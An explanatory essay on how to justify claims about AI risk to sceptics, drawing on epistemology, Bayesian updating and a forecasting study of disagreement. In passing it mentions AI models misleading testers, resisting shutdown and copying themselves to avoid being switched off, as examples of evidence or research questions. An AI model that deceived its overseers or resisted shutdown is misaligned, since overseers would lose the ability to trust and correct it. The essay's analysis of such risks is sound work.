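# Justifying Arguments for AI Safety to People Who Reject All Evidence

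## What it means to justify a claim to someone who rejects it

AI safety studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its case rests on a claim about AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who accept the claim cite experiments on existing systems, theoretical arguments about how machines pursue goals, and the judgement of researchers. Some unconvinced people can say what evidence would change their minds, but others seem to accept no evidence at all, and it is hard to know what anyone could justify to them. That problem belongs mostly to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and philosophers were working on it long before people worried about AI.

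Suppose Ruth thinks AI risk is serious and Tom does not. Ruth describes a laboratory test in which an AI model misled its testers. Tom says the researchers rigged the test to get that result. She tells him many AI researchers are worried, and he says they gain money and attention from alarm. She sets out the theoretical argument, and he calls it speculation because it concerns things that have never happened. When she mentions a real accident, he says it was a software fault, and engineers fix software faults. Finally, she asks what he would say if an AI system caused a disaster that killed many people. He replies that the people who built it would be to blame, so it still would not count as a risk from AI.

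Most of Tom's answers are sensible enough on their own, since researchers do contrive tests and people do profit from alarm. His last answer is odd because it suggests that he has a reply ready for anything that could happen. Ruth goes home feeling that she has lost the argument, but whether she has depends on what she needed to do.

### Being justified and justifying

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, warns against confusing the state of being justified, or having good reason to believe something, with the act of justifying, which usually means giving reasons to somebody else. He says that he might be justified in believing that there is milk on the table because he sees it there, even though he has done nothing to show that it is there. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, approvingly quotes the epistemologist Robert Audi, who compares being justified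 without having justified the belief to a small child having a good character but being unable to defend it against attack.

To extend Alston's case, suppose you saw a full carton of milk at breakfast and are now at work. Your husband calls from the supermarket to ask whether he should buy some. You say no, and he replies that people always misremember what is in the fridge. You took no photograph, and nobody else was in the kitchen. You still know that there is milk at home, even though you can't prove it to him.

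Leite (2004) takes a stricter view in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, arguing that for a normal adult, being justified in a belief is the same as being able to justify it. He asks the reader to imagine a man who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no answer when someone points this out. Most of us would conclude that the man should not be so sure. But the justification need not be fully put into words. An expert mechanic who is bad with words can tap the fuel pump and tell you to listen. The listener need not be persuaded either, since listeners may be "stubborn, dense or confused", and what matters is whether the reasons support the belief. So even on Leite's view, Tom's refusal does not show that Ruth is unjustified.

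Ruth should not take too much comfort from this, because nobody can see a future catastrophe the way people can see milk. Her belief rests on many others, about experiments, how developers train AI systems, and how companies behave under pressure. If those are poorly supported, so is hers. She may rely on experts for some of them, as Alston thinks he may believe that salt is made of sodium and chlorine because an expert told him so, but then some expert has to be able to defend them. For a claim of this kind, Leite seems closer to the truth than Alston. If nobody on Ruth's side could answer a serious objection, she ought to be less confident, however her conversation with Tom had gone.

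### Agrippa's trilemma

Instead of finding a separate fault in each piece of evidence, Tom could have kept asking "why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Skepticism* explains this technique, which the ancient Greek sceptics used and tradition credits to the philosopher Agrippa. When someone makes a claim, the sceptic asks for a reason. If the speaker gives none, the claim is a bare assumption. If the speaker offers the claim itself as the reason, or something that depends on it, the defence is circular. If the speaker offers a new reason, the sceptic asks for a reason to believe that, and the same options apply. Nobody can produce new reasons for ever, so every defence stops at an assumption or goes in a circle, unless it could somehow continue without end, which philosophers call an infinite regress.

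Ruth says that advanced AI might escape human control. When Tom asks why, she says that training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intended. He asks why he should believe that, and she cites some experiments in which the trained systems pursued something else. He asks why he should trust the experiments, and she says that experiments like these have been a good guide before. Tom then asks why something that was a good guide before should be a good guide now. Ruth can say that it just is, which is an assumption. She can say that relying on the past has always worked so far, which is circular. Or she can give another reason, which Tom can question in turn, and so on without end.

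Ruth can question Tom in the same way. Tom believes that the bridge on his way to work will hold his car. If Ruth asks why, he can say that engineers inspected it, and she can then ask why he trusts the engineers. After about four steps, he faces the same trilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the trilemma "perfectly general" and notes that it applies even to philosophers' own theories of justification. It also applies to anyone who asserts that AI is harmless. So Ruth's inability to end the questions doesn't count against AI safety in particular.

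Some philosophers have worried that the trilemma shows something much worse, namely that nobody is justified in believing anything. Call a belief "basic" if it is justified by something other than further beliefs. The encyclopedia's reconstruction then goes roughly like this:

1. A justified belief is either basic or owes its justification at least partly to other beliefs.
2. There are no basic beliefs.
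3. So a justified belief must get its justification from a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain is infinite, or contains a circle, or contains an unjustified belief.
5. Infinite chains do not justify.
6. Circular chains do not justify.
7. Chains containing unjustified beliefs do not justify.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

The argument looks valid, so anyone who rejects line 8 has to reject an earlier line. Foundationalists reject line 2. They say that an experience, such as seeing a tomato, can justify a belief without being a belief itself. Infinitists reject line 5 because they think a person needs only to have further reasons available when asked, and need not have rehearsed them all. Critics ask why a long series of unsupported reasons should do better than a single one. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another as a whole system, so the picture of a chain is wrong.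 *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (Zalabardo 2006) raises a prior doubt. Even if a persistent sceptic can always drive us to a regress, a circle or an assumption, someone still has to explain how this damages our position. It does so only if we add further principles, such as that a belief amounts to knowledge only if the believer has adequate evidence for it. Some philosophers deny that principle and hold that it can be enough for a reliable process, such as good eyesight, to have produced the belief.

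Philosophers have not settled which reply is right, and Ruth doesn't have to. But she cannot treat every "why?" as a sceptic's trick. If Tom asks why experiments on today's systems should be evidence about much more capable ones, that is a good question and she should answer it. As a rough test, if the same "why?" would equally undermine his belief about the bridge, the objection is not specific to AI.

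### The ambitious project and the modest project

Pryor distinguishes two ways of responding to a sceptic, in his case a philosopher who doubts that our senses give us any reason to believe in the world around us. The ambitious project is to refute the sceptic using only premises the sceptic allows. The modest project is to establish, to our own satisfaction, that we may justifiably believe what the sceptic denies. It involves finding where the sceptic's argument goes wrong while keeping as many of our ordinary beliefs as we can, and it lets us use premises the sceptic would reject. Pryor thinks the ambitious project is unlikely to succeed, and he pursues the modest one with a theory of perception inspired by G. E. Moore, who held that he knew he had hands though he could not prove it.

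An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that the person addressed would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. Such an argument fails in the ambitious project, but in the modest project the sceptic's refusal of a premise is not by itself a reason to drop it.

For the ambitious project, Ruth would have to find claims that Tom already accepts and argue from them to AI risk. If he accepts nothing, she cannot begin. The modest project would be to work out whether she and others may go on thinking that the risk is serious, given everything they have reason to believe, and it does not require Tom to agree with the result.

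The modest project is hard to apply here, though. Pryor starts from beliefs that practically everybody holds, about hands and tables. Moore could reasonably say that he was surer of his hands than of any premise in a sceptical argument. Ruth cannot say the same about AI risk, on which informed people disagree. And if "our own satisfaction" only means the satisfaction of people who already agree, even a flat-earth society can complete a modest project, so Ruth needs to satisfy a more critical audience than her friends.

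Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher of religion, proposes that the two sides of a debate address a neutral agnostic, someone with no leaning either way who hears both of them out. He thinks it is too much to demand that a successful argument force everyone to agree, or that it convert a committed opponent. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) discuss the proposal in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, a review of his book on the problem of evil. They like it but point out that, by van Inwagen's own reckoning, no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis would win over even the agnostic. They suggest counting an argument as a success if it makes the agnostic more inclined to accept the conclusion.

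That suits AI risk rather well, since the dispute is largely about probability. Ruth's modest project succeeds if a fair-minded listener, having heard both her case and Tom's best objections, would take the risk more seriously than before. Tom cannot just say "I don't accept that", because he has to give the listener a reason not to accept it either.

### Whether an argument could move everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, argues against the idea that an argument could convince every possible mind in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. He considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has roughly two to the trillionth power chances to be false. So for any argument, however convincing to us, we should expect at least one possible mind that does not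 accept it.

He also explains how a mind could reject any argument. A mind is a physical system, and its agreement with an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor outputting +3 volts. Somebody could build a nearly identical system with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. In Yudkowsky's words, "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

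Two reasoners can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they start with different priors, the probabilities they give to claims before seeing new evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, then uses Laplace's rule of succession to put the chance of red on the next draw at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another reasoner, who starts with different beliefs about the barrel, can see the same five balls, apply the rules of probability correctly, and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky says that stripping away all their assumptions would leave a rock, not an unbiased core that could decide between them.

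People who call an argument universally compelling mean that it would persuade anyone sufficiently sane and intelligent, not that it would persuade a rock, a pocket calculator, or a mind built to reject logic. Plenty of arguments in mathematics are universally compelling in that sense. This definition works as long as "sane" does not come to mean "persuaded by our arguments", because then every argument would be compelling to the sane. One way to avoid this is to call a mind sane if it tends to reach true conclusions from many different kinds of evidence. It is then an open question whether all sane minds would accept a particular argument about AI.

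Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel any neurologically intact human, which Tom is, as far as anyone knows. So the essay shows that Ruth has no guarantee of persuading him, but not that she can't. The lack of a guarantee is no objection to her claim, since even the claim that the sky is blue isn't guaranteed to persuade every mind. It doesn't support her claim either, because a mind that would believe in AI risk whatever it heard is just as easy to build.

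### What an argument for AI safety has to establish

Ruth has to show only that the risk is large enough to warrant precaution. People fit smoke alarms without predicting a fire. Tom talks as if she had to prove that disaster is coming, which is a much stronger claim.

A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, *r* the share of that probability which the precaution would remove, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the precaution. On a simple reckoning the precaution is worth taking when

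*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

To use invented figures, if *p* is 2 per cent and the precaution reduces it by a tenth, the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.2 percentage points. The precaution is then worth its cost if a catastrophe would cause a loss more than 500 times as large. Someone could accept all of this and still think there is a 98 per cent chance that things will be fine.

The formula also leaves plenty of room for honest disagreement. Tom could accept Ruth's *p* and argue that the precaution would not work, or that it is too great a burden. Testing a system before its release is far less burdensome than halting AI development altogether, so the two need very different arguments, and no single probability settles both. Ruth also needs positive reasons to think that *p* is not negligible, because if an enormous *L* could make up for any *p*, however tiny, then any sufficiently terrible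 story would justify any precaution.

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, argues that an argument succeeds when ideal listeners would find that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence, and he takes three possible standards from the law. Preponderance of the evidence means that the conclusion is more likely true than not, and clear and convincing evidence means that it is substantially more likely true than not. The third, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is the standard in criminal trials. Hanna points out that juries have a special reason to be this strict, because they are also deciding whether to hold someone criminally liable. He thinks this standard is too strict for philosophical arguments, and it seems too strict for a case for precaution as well.

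If Ruth has to meet the preponderance standard, she has to show that the risk is more likely than not big enough to act on. She can do this without showing that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

Some epistemologists hold that how much justification you need also depends on the consequences of being wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be good enough for most people, but perhaps not for a diabetic who needs sugar quickly. This view has critics, but if it is even roughly right, someone who proposes to release a powerful AI system on the assumption that it is safe needs better grounds for that assumption than someone choosing a new phone needs for theirs. However, high stakes don't make a catastrophe more probable, and the stakes are also high when a precaution requires large sacrifices.

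### Three kinds of sceptic

People who say "I don't believe it" about AI risk can mean quite different things. A few may be sceptics about all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Pyrrhonian scepticism" for the view that we should suspend judgement about everything, including that view itself. A sincere Pyrrhonian has no particular disagreement with Ruth, because they suspend judgement equally about whether AI is dangerous and whether it is safe. They therefore cannot join Tom in saying that there is nothing to worry about. Much the same is true of people who hold the narrower and more common opinion that nobody can know anything about future AI, since suspending judgement about a risk does not mean setting its probability at zero.

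A dogmatic sceptic about AI risk is someone who would not revise their denial or doubt of it, whatever the evidence. (Sextus Empiricus, the ancient author who recorded Agrippa's technique, used "dogmatist" for anyone who was not a sceptic, so in his usage the phrase is a contradiction.) On other subjects, they may accept the usual sort of evidence, as when they trust bridges, doctors and weather forecasts. Tom's last answer makes him sound like a dogmatic sceptic, but he may just have been tired of his sister, and a single conversation is weak evidence.

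Unlike a dogmatic sceptic, a doubter would reconsider if Ruth came back with a test that nobody had rigged. The two are easy to confuse because they may think AI risk equally improbable and give the same reply about the rigged test.

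## How a person can come to reject every piece of evidence

To tell a dogmatic sceptic from a doubter, Ruth needs to know why her evidence doesn't shift Tom's belief. Bayes' rule, which many philosophers and statisticians treat as the ideal way to revise a belief, allows only a few explanations, and some are more reasonable than they look to Ruth.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the claim that the risk is real and E a piece of evidence. P(H) is Tom's prior, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(H | E) is the probability he should give the claim once he has seen it. Bayes' rule is

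P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same rule holds for not-H, the claim that there is no such risk. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

After someone sees evidence for a claim, their new odds are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Tom puts the risk at 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99, and Ruth shows him a test result that is nine times as probable if the risk is real. His odds become 9 to 99, or about 8.3 per cent, so he still thinks she is probably wrong but is less sure of it.

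Tom's belief stays exactly the same only if his prior probability is 0 or 1, or if he considers the evidence equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Distrust of the source can push the ratio towards 1, even for evidence that would be strong if he believed it.

### A prior of zero

If Tom's prior is zero, his odds are zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. (If he then sees something that he also thought impossible, the rule gives no answer.) In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes asks what probability you would give to the hypothesis that a Mr Smith can always guess which number you have written down. "To say zero is too dogmatic", he writes, because then no amount of evidence could change your mind.

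A very small prior differs from a prior of zero because evidence can still raise it. Someone who gives a claim one chance in a billion needs only nine independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, to reach roughly even odds. A tenth piece would take them to about 91 per cent. But after the first two pieces they are still at one in ten million, which is hard to tell from zero in conversation.

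In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when people who keep looking at the same evidence will come to agree. It applies to two people who start with different priors, watch the same endless stream of observations, and update by Bayes' rule. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of the future will eventually converge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain that the two must agree on which events are possible, but can disagree by any amount about how probable those events are.

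QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with coin tosses. One observer starts by expecting heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent, but both are open to other possibilities. The true chance of heads is 65 per cent, and after 600 tosses their estimates are only about one percentage point apart. (Because the coin has a fixed bias, this result follows from a related theorem.) A different pair never get any closer, because one is certain that the chance of heads is 30 per cent and the other that it is 75 per cent. Each has ruled out the long-run results that the other expects. A prior of zero breaks the same condition, so if Tom rules out a catastrophe that Ruth thinks possible, the theorem no longer guarantees that they will ever agree.

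Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long the two observers' forecasts take to converge. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with different biases, and after 2,000 tosses the observers' forecasts of the whole future still differed substantially for about a third of them. Convergence was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, which the optimistic observer had thought extremely improbable. Nobody will be able to observe 2,000 civilisations building advanced AI and count the disasters, so Ruth cannot just wait for forecasts to converge.

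### Evidence that would look the same either way

A likelihood ratio of 1 is often correct. If Ruth shows Tom a threatening poem that someone asked a chatbot to write, he can fairly say that a harmless chatbot would have written it too. It becomes a problem when he says this about all evidence, as he seemed to when he told her that even a disaster that killed many people would not count.

Tom cannot consistently count quiet years as evidence that AI is safe and dismiss a year with a serious accident. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 1, so if its absence is evidence of safety, its occurrence must be evidence of danger. Suppose Tom thinks a year without a serious AI accident has a probability of 0.95 if AI is safe and 0.80 if it is dangerous. Each quiet year should then multiply his odds that AI is dangerous by about 0.84. But a year with a serious accident has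 a probability of 0.05 if AI is safe and 0.20 if it is dangerous, so it should multiply those odds by four. If he insists that neither kind of year is evidence, he is consistent, but then he can't use "nothing has gone wrong so far" to justify his confidence and needs to give another reason.

Evidence can also push two people in opposite directions without either of them making a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that shared evidence drives two people further apart on a claim exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the less confident person and above 1 for the more confident one. In their example, two polling experts forecasting an election between two parties learn which candidate has won each party's primary. One expert considers the first party's winner a weak candidate and lowers the probability of that party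 winning the election from 5/12 to 1/3. The other considers her the strongest candidate in the race and raises it from 7/12 to 2/3.

If an AI company delayed a product because it had failed a safety test, Ruth might take this as evidence that the product was dangerous, while Tom might take it as evidence that companies catch their own problems. They would be disagreeing about a second question, how well companies police themselves. Earlier work that *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reviews suggests that Bayesians move apart only when they are uncertain about something besides the matter in dispute. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) goes further and argues that an unbiased population will often polarise. So if Tom is more sceptical after seeing Ruth's evidence, she can't conclude from this alone that he is being unreasonable, and she would do better to ask him how well he thinks companies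 police themselves.

### Distrust of the source

Jaynes's main example of distrust is a set of telepathy experiments, discussed in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter. A published report claimed that Mrs Gloria Stewart tried to guess 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Luck alone would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the report she made 9,410, which is almost 26 standard deviations above that. If telepathy and luck were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would begin with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

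There are other explanations for Mrs Stewart's score besides luck and telepathy. The experimenters may have made mistakes in their records or left out the days when she did badly. She may have seen the answers in a small mirror, or someone may have made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Deception would make 9,410 correct guesses about as likely as telepathy would, and he thinks each form of it is more probable than telepathy before considering the score. The score rules out luck, so he mostly believes in deception, and more impressive results would make him believe in it more firmly.

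Jaynes says that this kind of experiment could never convince him, but that he is not being dogmatic. His prior for telepathy was about one in ten billion, not zero, and he would change his mind if someone could first make deception less probable than telepathy. To others he looks just like a man who refuses all evidence, and the telepathy researchers presumably thought he was one.

The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that Tom gives a 1 per cent chance to the risk being real, 79 per cent to there being no risk and honest reporters, and 20 per cent to there being no risk and reporters who exaggerate regardless. The chance of an alarming report is 90 per cent if the risk is real, 10 per cent if there is no risk and reporters are honest, and 90 per cent if there is no risk and they exaggerate.

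Tom updates on the first report by multiplying each prior by the probability of the report, which gives 0.009, 0.079 and 0.180. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.268, gives his new probabilities. He updates on later reports in the same way.

| | Risk is real | No risk, honest reports | No risk, exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| After one alarming report | 3.4% | 29.5% | 67.2% |
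| After two | 4.6% | 4.4% | 91.0% |
| After a third, from a source with no motive to exaggerate | 30.0% | 3.3% | 66.7% |

After two reports, Tom's belief in exaggeration has passed 90 per cent, while his belief in the risk has risen only a little. More reports of this kind will barely raise it further. They are equally likely under real risk and under exaggeration, so exaggeration stays twenty times as probable as real risk, and Tom's belief in the risk can never pass 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, however many reports Ruth sends. For him, the first report had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, the second about 1.4, and a third from the same people would have about 1.04.

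When a person distrusts the usual reporters, the kind of evidence can matter more than the amount. Suppose the third report instead comes from someone with no motive to exaggerate. It has a probability of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it isn't, whether or not the usual reporters are exaggerating. This one report raises Tom's belief in the risk to 30 per cent, which a thousand more of the usual kind could not have done.

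This depends on Tom accepting that the new source is independent. If he thinks this source has an even chance of exaggerating too, the figure is about 8 per cent instead of 30. He can always say that all the sources are colluding, but then more and more people must be exaggerating, and he should find that less probable than his original suspicion of a few.

The example also shows why Blackwell and Dubins's theorem cannot settle this dispute. The theorem is about forecasts of what the two people will observe, and here they observe reports. Suppose that Ruth starts with a 40 per cent probability that the risk is real, 50 per cent that there is no risk and the reports are honest, and 10 per cent that the reports are exaggerated. After a long run of alarming reports, she and Tom will both give the next report a 90 per cent chance of being alarming, but she will put the probability of a real risk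 at nearly 80 per cent and he will put it at under 5.

Jaynes also makes the stronger claim that if we think deception is more probable than the thing claimed, hearing the claim affects us in the opposite way from what the claimant intended. A reader of *Converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reprints the passage, objected that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, so hearing it should never make us believe it less. The arithmetic above supports this objection, since Tom's belief in the risk never falls.

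Tom's belief in the risk can fall if he doubts that the reported result occurred at all. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) uses a rule in which a person works out what they would believe if the evidence were real and what they would believe if it were not, then averages the two, weighted by how likely they think the evidence is to be real. Suppose the test result that would raise Tom from 1 per cent to 8.3 had a probability of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.1 if not. Before Ruth said anything, he would have given such a result about an 11 per cent chance of occurring. If he half believes her report, he goes to about 4.2 per cent. If he thinks the result is no more probable than he did before, he stays at 1 per cent. If he thinks it less probable because Ruth reported it, he ends up below 1 per cent.

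The problem gets worse if people distrust anyone who disagrees with them. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) describes simulations in which people give less weight to evidence from those whose beliefs are further from their own. Everyone receives the same data, yet people with high confidence in a claim tend to become more confident, while those with low confidence tend to become less so. As the groups drift apart, they trust each other less, which drives them further apart. The simulated groups polarised more often when people discounted each other's evidence more heavily.

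If Tom distrusts people because they are worried about AI, no source can convince him that the worry is justified. A researcher who started out on his side and then found something alarming would lose Tom's trust by saying so. The safest way to check whether he reasons like this is to ask what he thinks of people who changed their minds.

Distrust can end when doubters get something they can check for themselves. Jaynes recalls that when Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. In 1803 a fall at Laigle in France left fragments that scientists could study, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds. Jaynes had a similar experience on a smaller scale, after he and a colleague found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thinks people would have believed them at once if they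 had claimed a 50 per cent improvement, but other researchers found it easier to believe that they were charlatans. The method won acceptance after they gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try it on data they chose themselves.

Jaynes is less convincing about why scientists agree more easily than politicians do. He says scientists rightly trust one another because a reported experiment turns out to have been wrong only about once in a decade. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this with understandable dismay in *Ed Jaynes outta control* (2017). Tom doesn't have to trust a study just because scientists did it. But if he distrusts AI safety researchers in particular, he should be able to say what makes them less trustworthy than the engineers who inspected his bridge.

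### Arguments one cannot refute

Besides rejecting reports, Tom might listen to a theoretical argument for AI risk, find nothing wrong with it, and still refuse to believe it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this habit in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Reading other cranks broke the cycle. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

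He puts the point in terms of probability. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then the fact that an argument convinces you has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your prior. Alexander thinks that most people are right to do this most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He suspects that some clever people become terrorists because nobody has ever argued them into something stupid before, so they haven't learned to be careful. (This differs from Saul Kripke's paradox, in which someone ignores contrary evidence because they already know the answer.)

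This is a good defence of Tom, up to a point. Arguments about AI risk are often long and unfamiliar, and he cannot check many of the steps. If Ruth is a better debater than he is, he learns very little about AI from losing the argument to her.

However, a likelihood ratio of 1 means only that he should keep his prior. If he put the risk at 2 per cent before the argument, he should still put it at 2 per cent afterwards, and that may be enough to justify some precautions. Alexander goes too far when he says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. The same reasoning applies to clever arguments that AI is harmless, so Tom can't use it to ignore Ruth's arguments while accepting those on his own side.

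It also covers only arguments whose truth Tom cannot judge. If Ruth brings him an experiment he can repeat, or an argument short enough to check step by step, he can judge it by more than its persuasiveness. Alexander mostly limits his own refusals to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He could defer to the professors on ancient history because they broadly agreed. Informed people disagree about AI risk, so deferring to them would not lead Tom to the opinion he holds now.

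Alexander admits that the habit also has a drawback. People who never acquire it are more likely to end up believing in Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Tom can reasonably leave that work to others, as long as he listens when they bring him something he can check.

### Questions that tell the cases apart

Ruth cannot see Tom's prior or his likelihood ratios, but she can ask about them. A good first question is "What would you expect to see if you were wrong?" If he can describe something that would be more probable if he were wrong than if he were right, then he gives at least one piece of evidence a likelihood ratio other than 1. She should ask before she shows him anything, and preferably write down his answer, because a result is much easier to explain away once you know it.

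If Tom says "nothing", Ruth still doesn't know whether his prior is zero or he just can't think of any relevant evidence. To tell the difference, she could use a method Jaynes borrows from the statistician I. J. Good, which is to imagine an experiment and ask how much evidence it would take to make you unsure. Ruth could ask Tom to suppose that ten laboratories, all expecting to find nothing, had independently found that their AI systems resisted being switched off. If ten is not enough, she can try a hundred. Tom will start to feel uncomfortable at some number unless his prior is zero.

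If Tom says the laboratories would be lying, Ruth should ask whom he would believe, and what evidence he has that the others are dishonest. *E. T. Jaynes Explains Why People Aren't Convinced by Climate Change Evidence*, a blog post, asks something similar of readers who have just read two essays on opposite sides of the climate debate. It asks whether they thought one writer was honest and the other dishonest, and whether they had any evidence for this apart from the essays. Before the post appeared, two commenters on the earlier one had already begun a heated argument about which writer was the liar. If Tom's only evidence that researchers exaggerate is that they say alarming things, he is assuming that those things are false. But if he can point to financial motives or to earlier predictions that failed, Ruth can investigate them.

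She can find out whether he is just wary of clever arguments by asking if an equally clever argument that AI is safe would also fail to persuade him. She could also ask which step of her argument he would want to check, and who could check it for him.

Tom's answers are not conclusive. Plenty of reasonable people can't say on the spot what would change their minds, and an educated Frenchman in 1790 might not have been able to say what would change his about meteorites. It is also easy to promise to change your mind about something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose Tom says, as a doubter would, that he would take notice if an engineer he used to work with, who thinks the whole subject is nonsense, ran the test himself and got the same result. If the engineer does get that result, Ruth will learn more from whether Tom thinks again or tells her that they must have got to the engineer too.

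## What people who dismiss AI risk actually disagree about

In the spring of 2023, researchers asked a group of people who disagreed sharply about AI risk what might change their minds, after giving them ample opportunity to persuade one another.

### Whether anything would change their minds

The researchers worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. In the summer of 2022, the institute had run a tournament on threats to humanity. The experts on those threats disagreed widely with the superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Neither group persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much, according to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in the online reference work You On AI Field Guide.

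The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up. The institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts suggested by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The table gives the median answer in each group.

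| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
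| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups ended nearly as far apart as they began, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had shifted their views. Each side understood the other's case and could summarise it well, so from the outside their continued disagreement looks like dogmatism.

But the institute also asked them to find cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that such demonstrations would shift their views. They were doubters whom evidence could persuade, unlike Tom, who had told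 Ruth that even a disaster wouldn't count as evidence.

On average, the participants' own forecasts implied that answering this sort of question would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. This need not mean they were stubborn, because anyone with a very low estimate who would raise it sharply after a particular result must think that result unlikely. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and says that a bad result from METR would raise it to 5 per cent. He must think the chance of that result is at most 2.4 per cent (0.12/5), because otherwise his overall estimate would already be higher.

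The study is a limited test for dogmatism. It included only eleven sceptics, and people who accept no evidence are unlikely to volunteer to spend 80 hours considering it. The participants also only predicted how they would react. Still, some people who dismissed the risk have publicly changed their minds. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

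Nobody seems to have counted the dogmatic sceptics in the general public, where Tom would be. There is little sign of them among people who have studied the question.

### Whether they know the arguments

Ruth may suspect instead that people dismiss AI risk because they have never heard the case for it. The superforecasters had heard it at length, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many AI researchers have not. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. About two thirds of the experts surveyed were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

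Field asked the experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had at most heard of the phrase. He also asked whether they agreed with nine statements based on common objections, for example that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly.

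The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could switch them off, and that people overstate the risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they were more likely to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the other experts.

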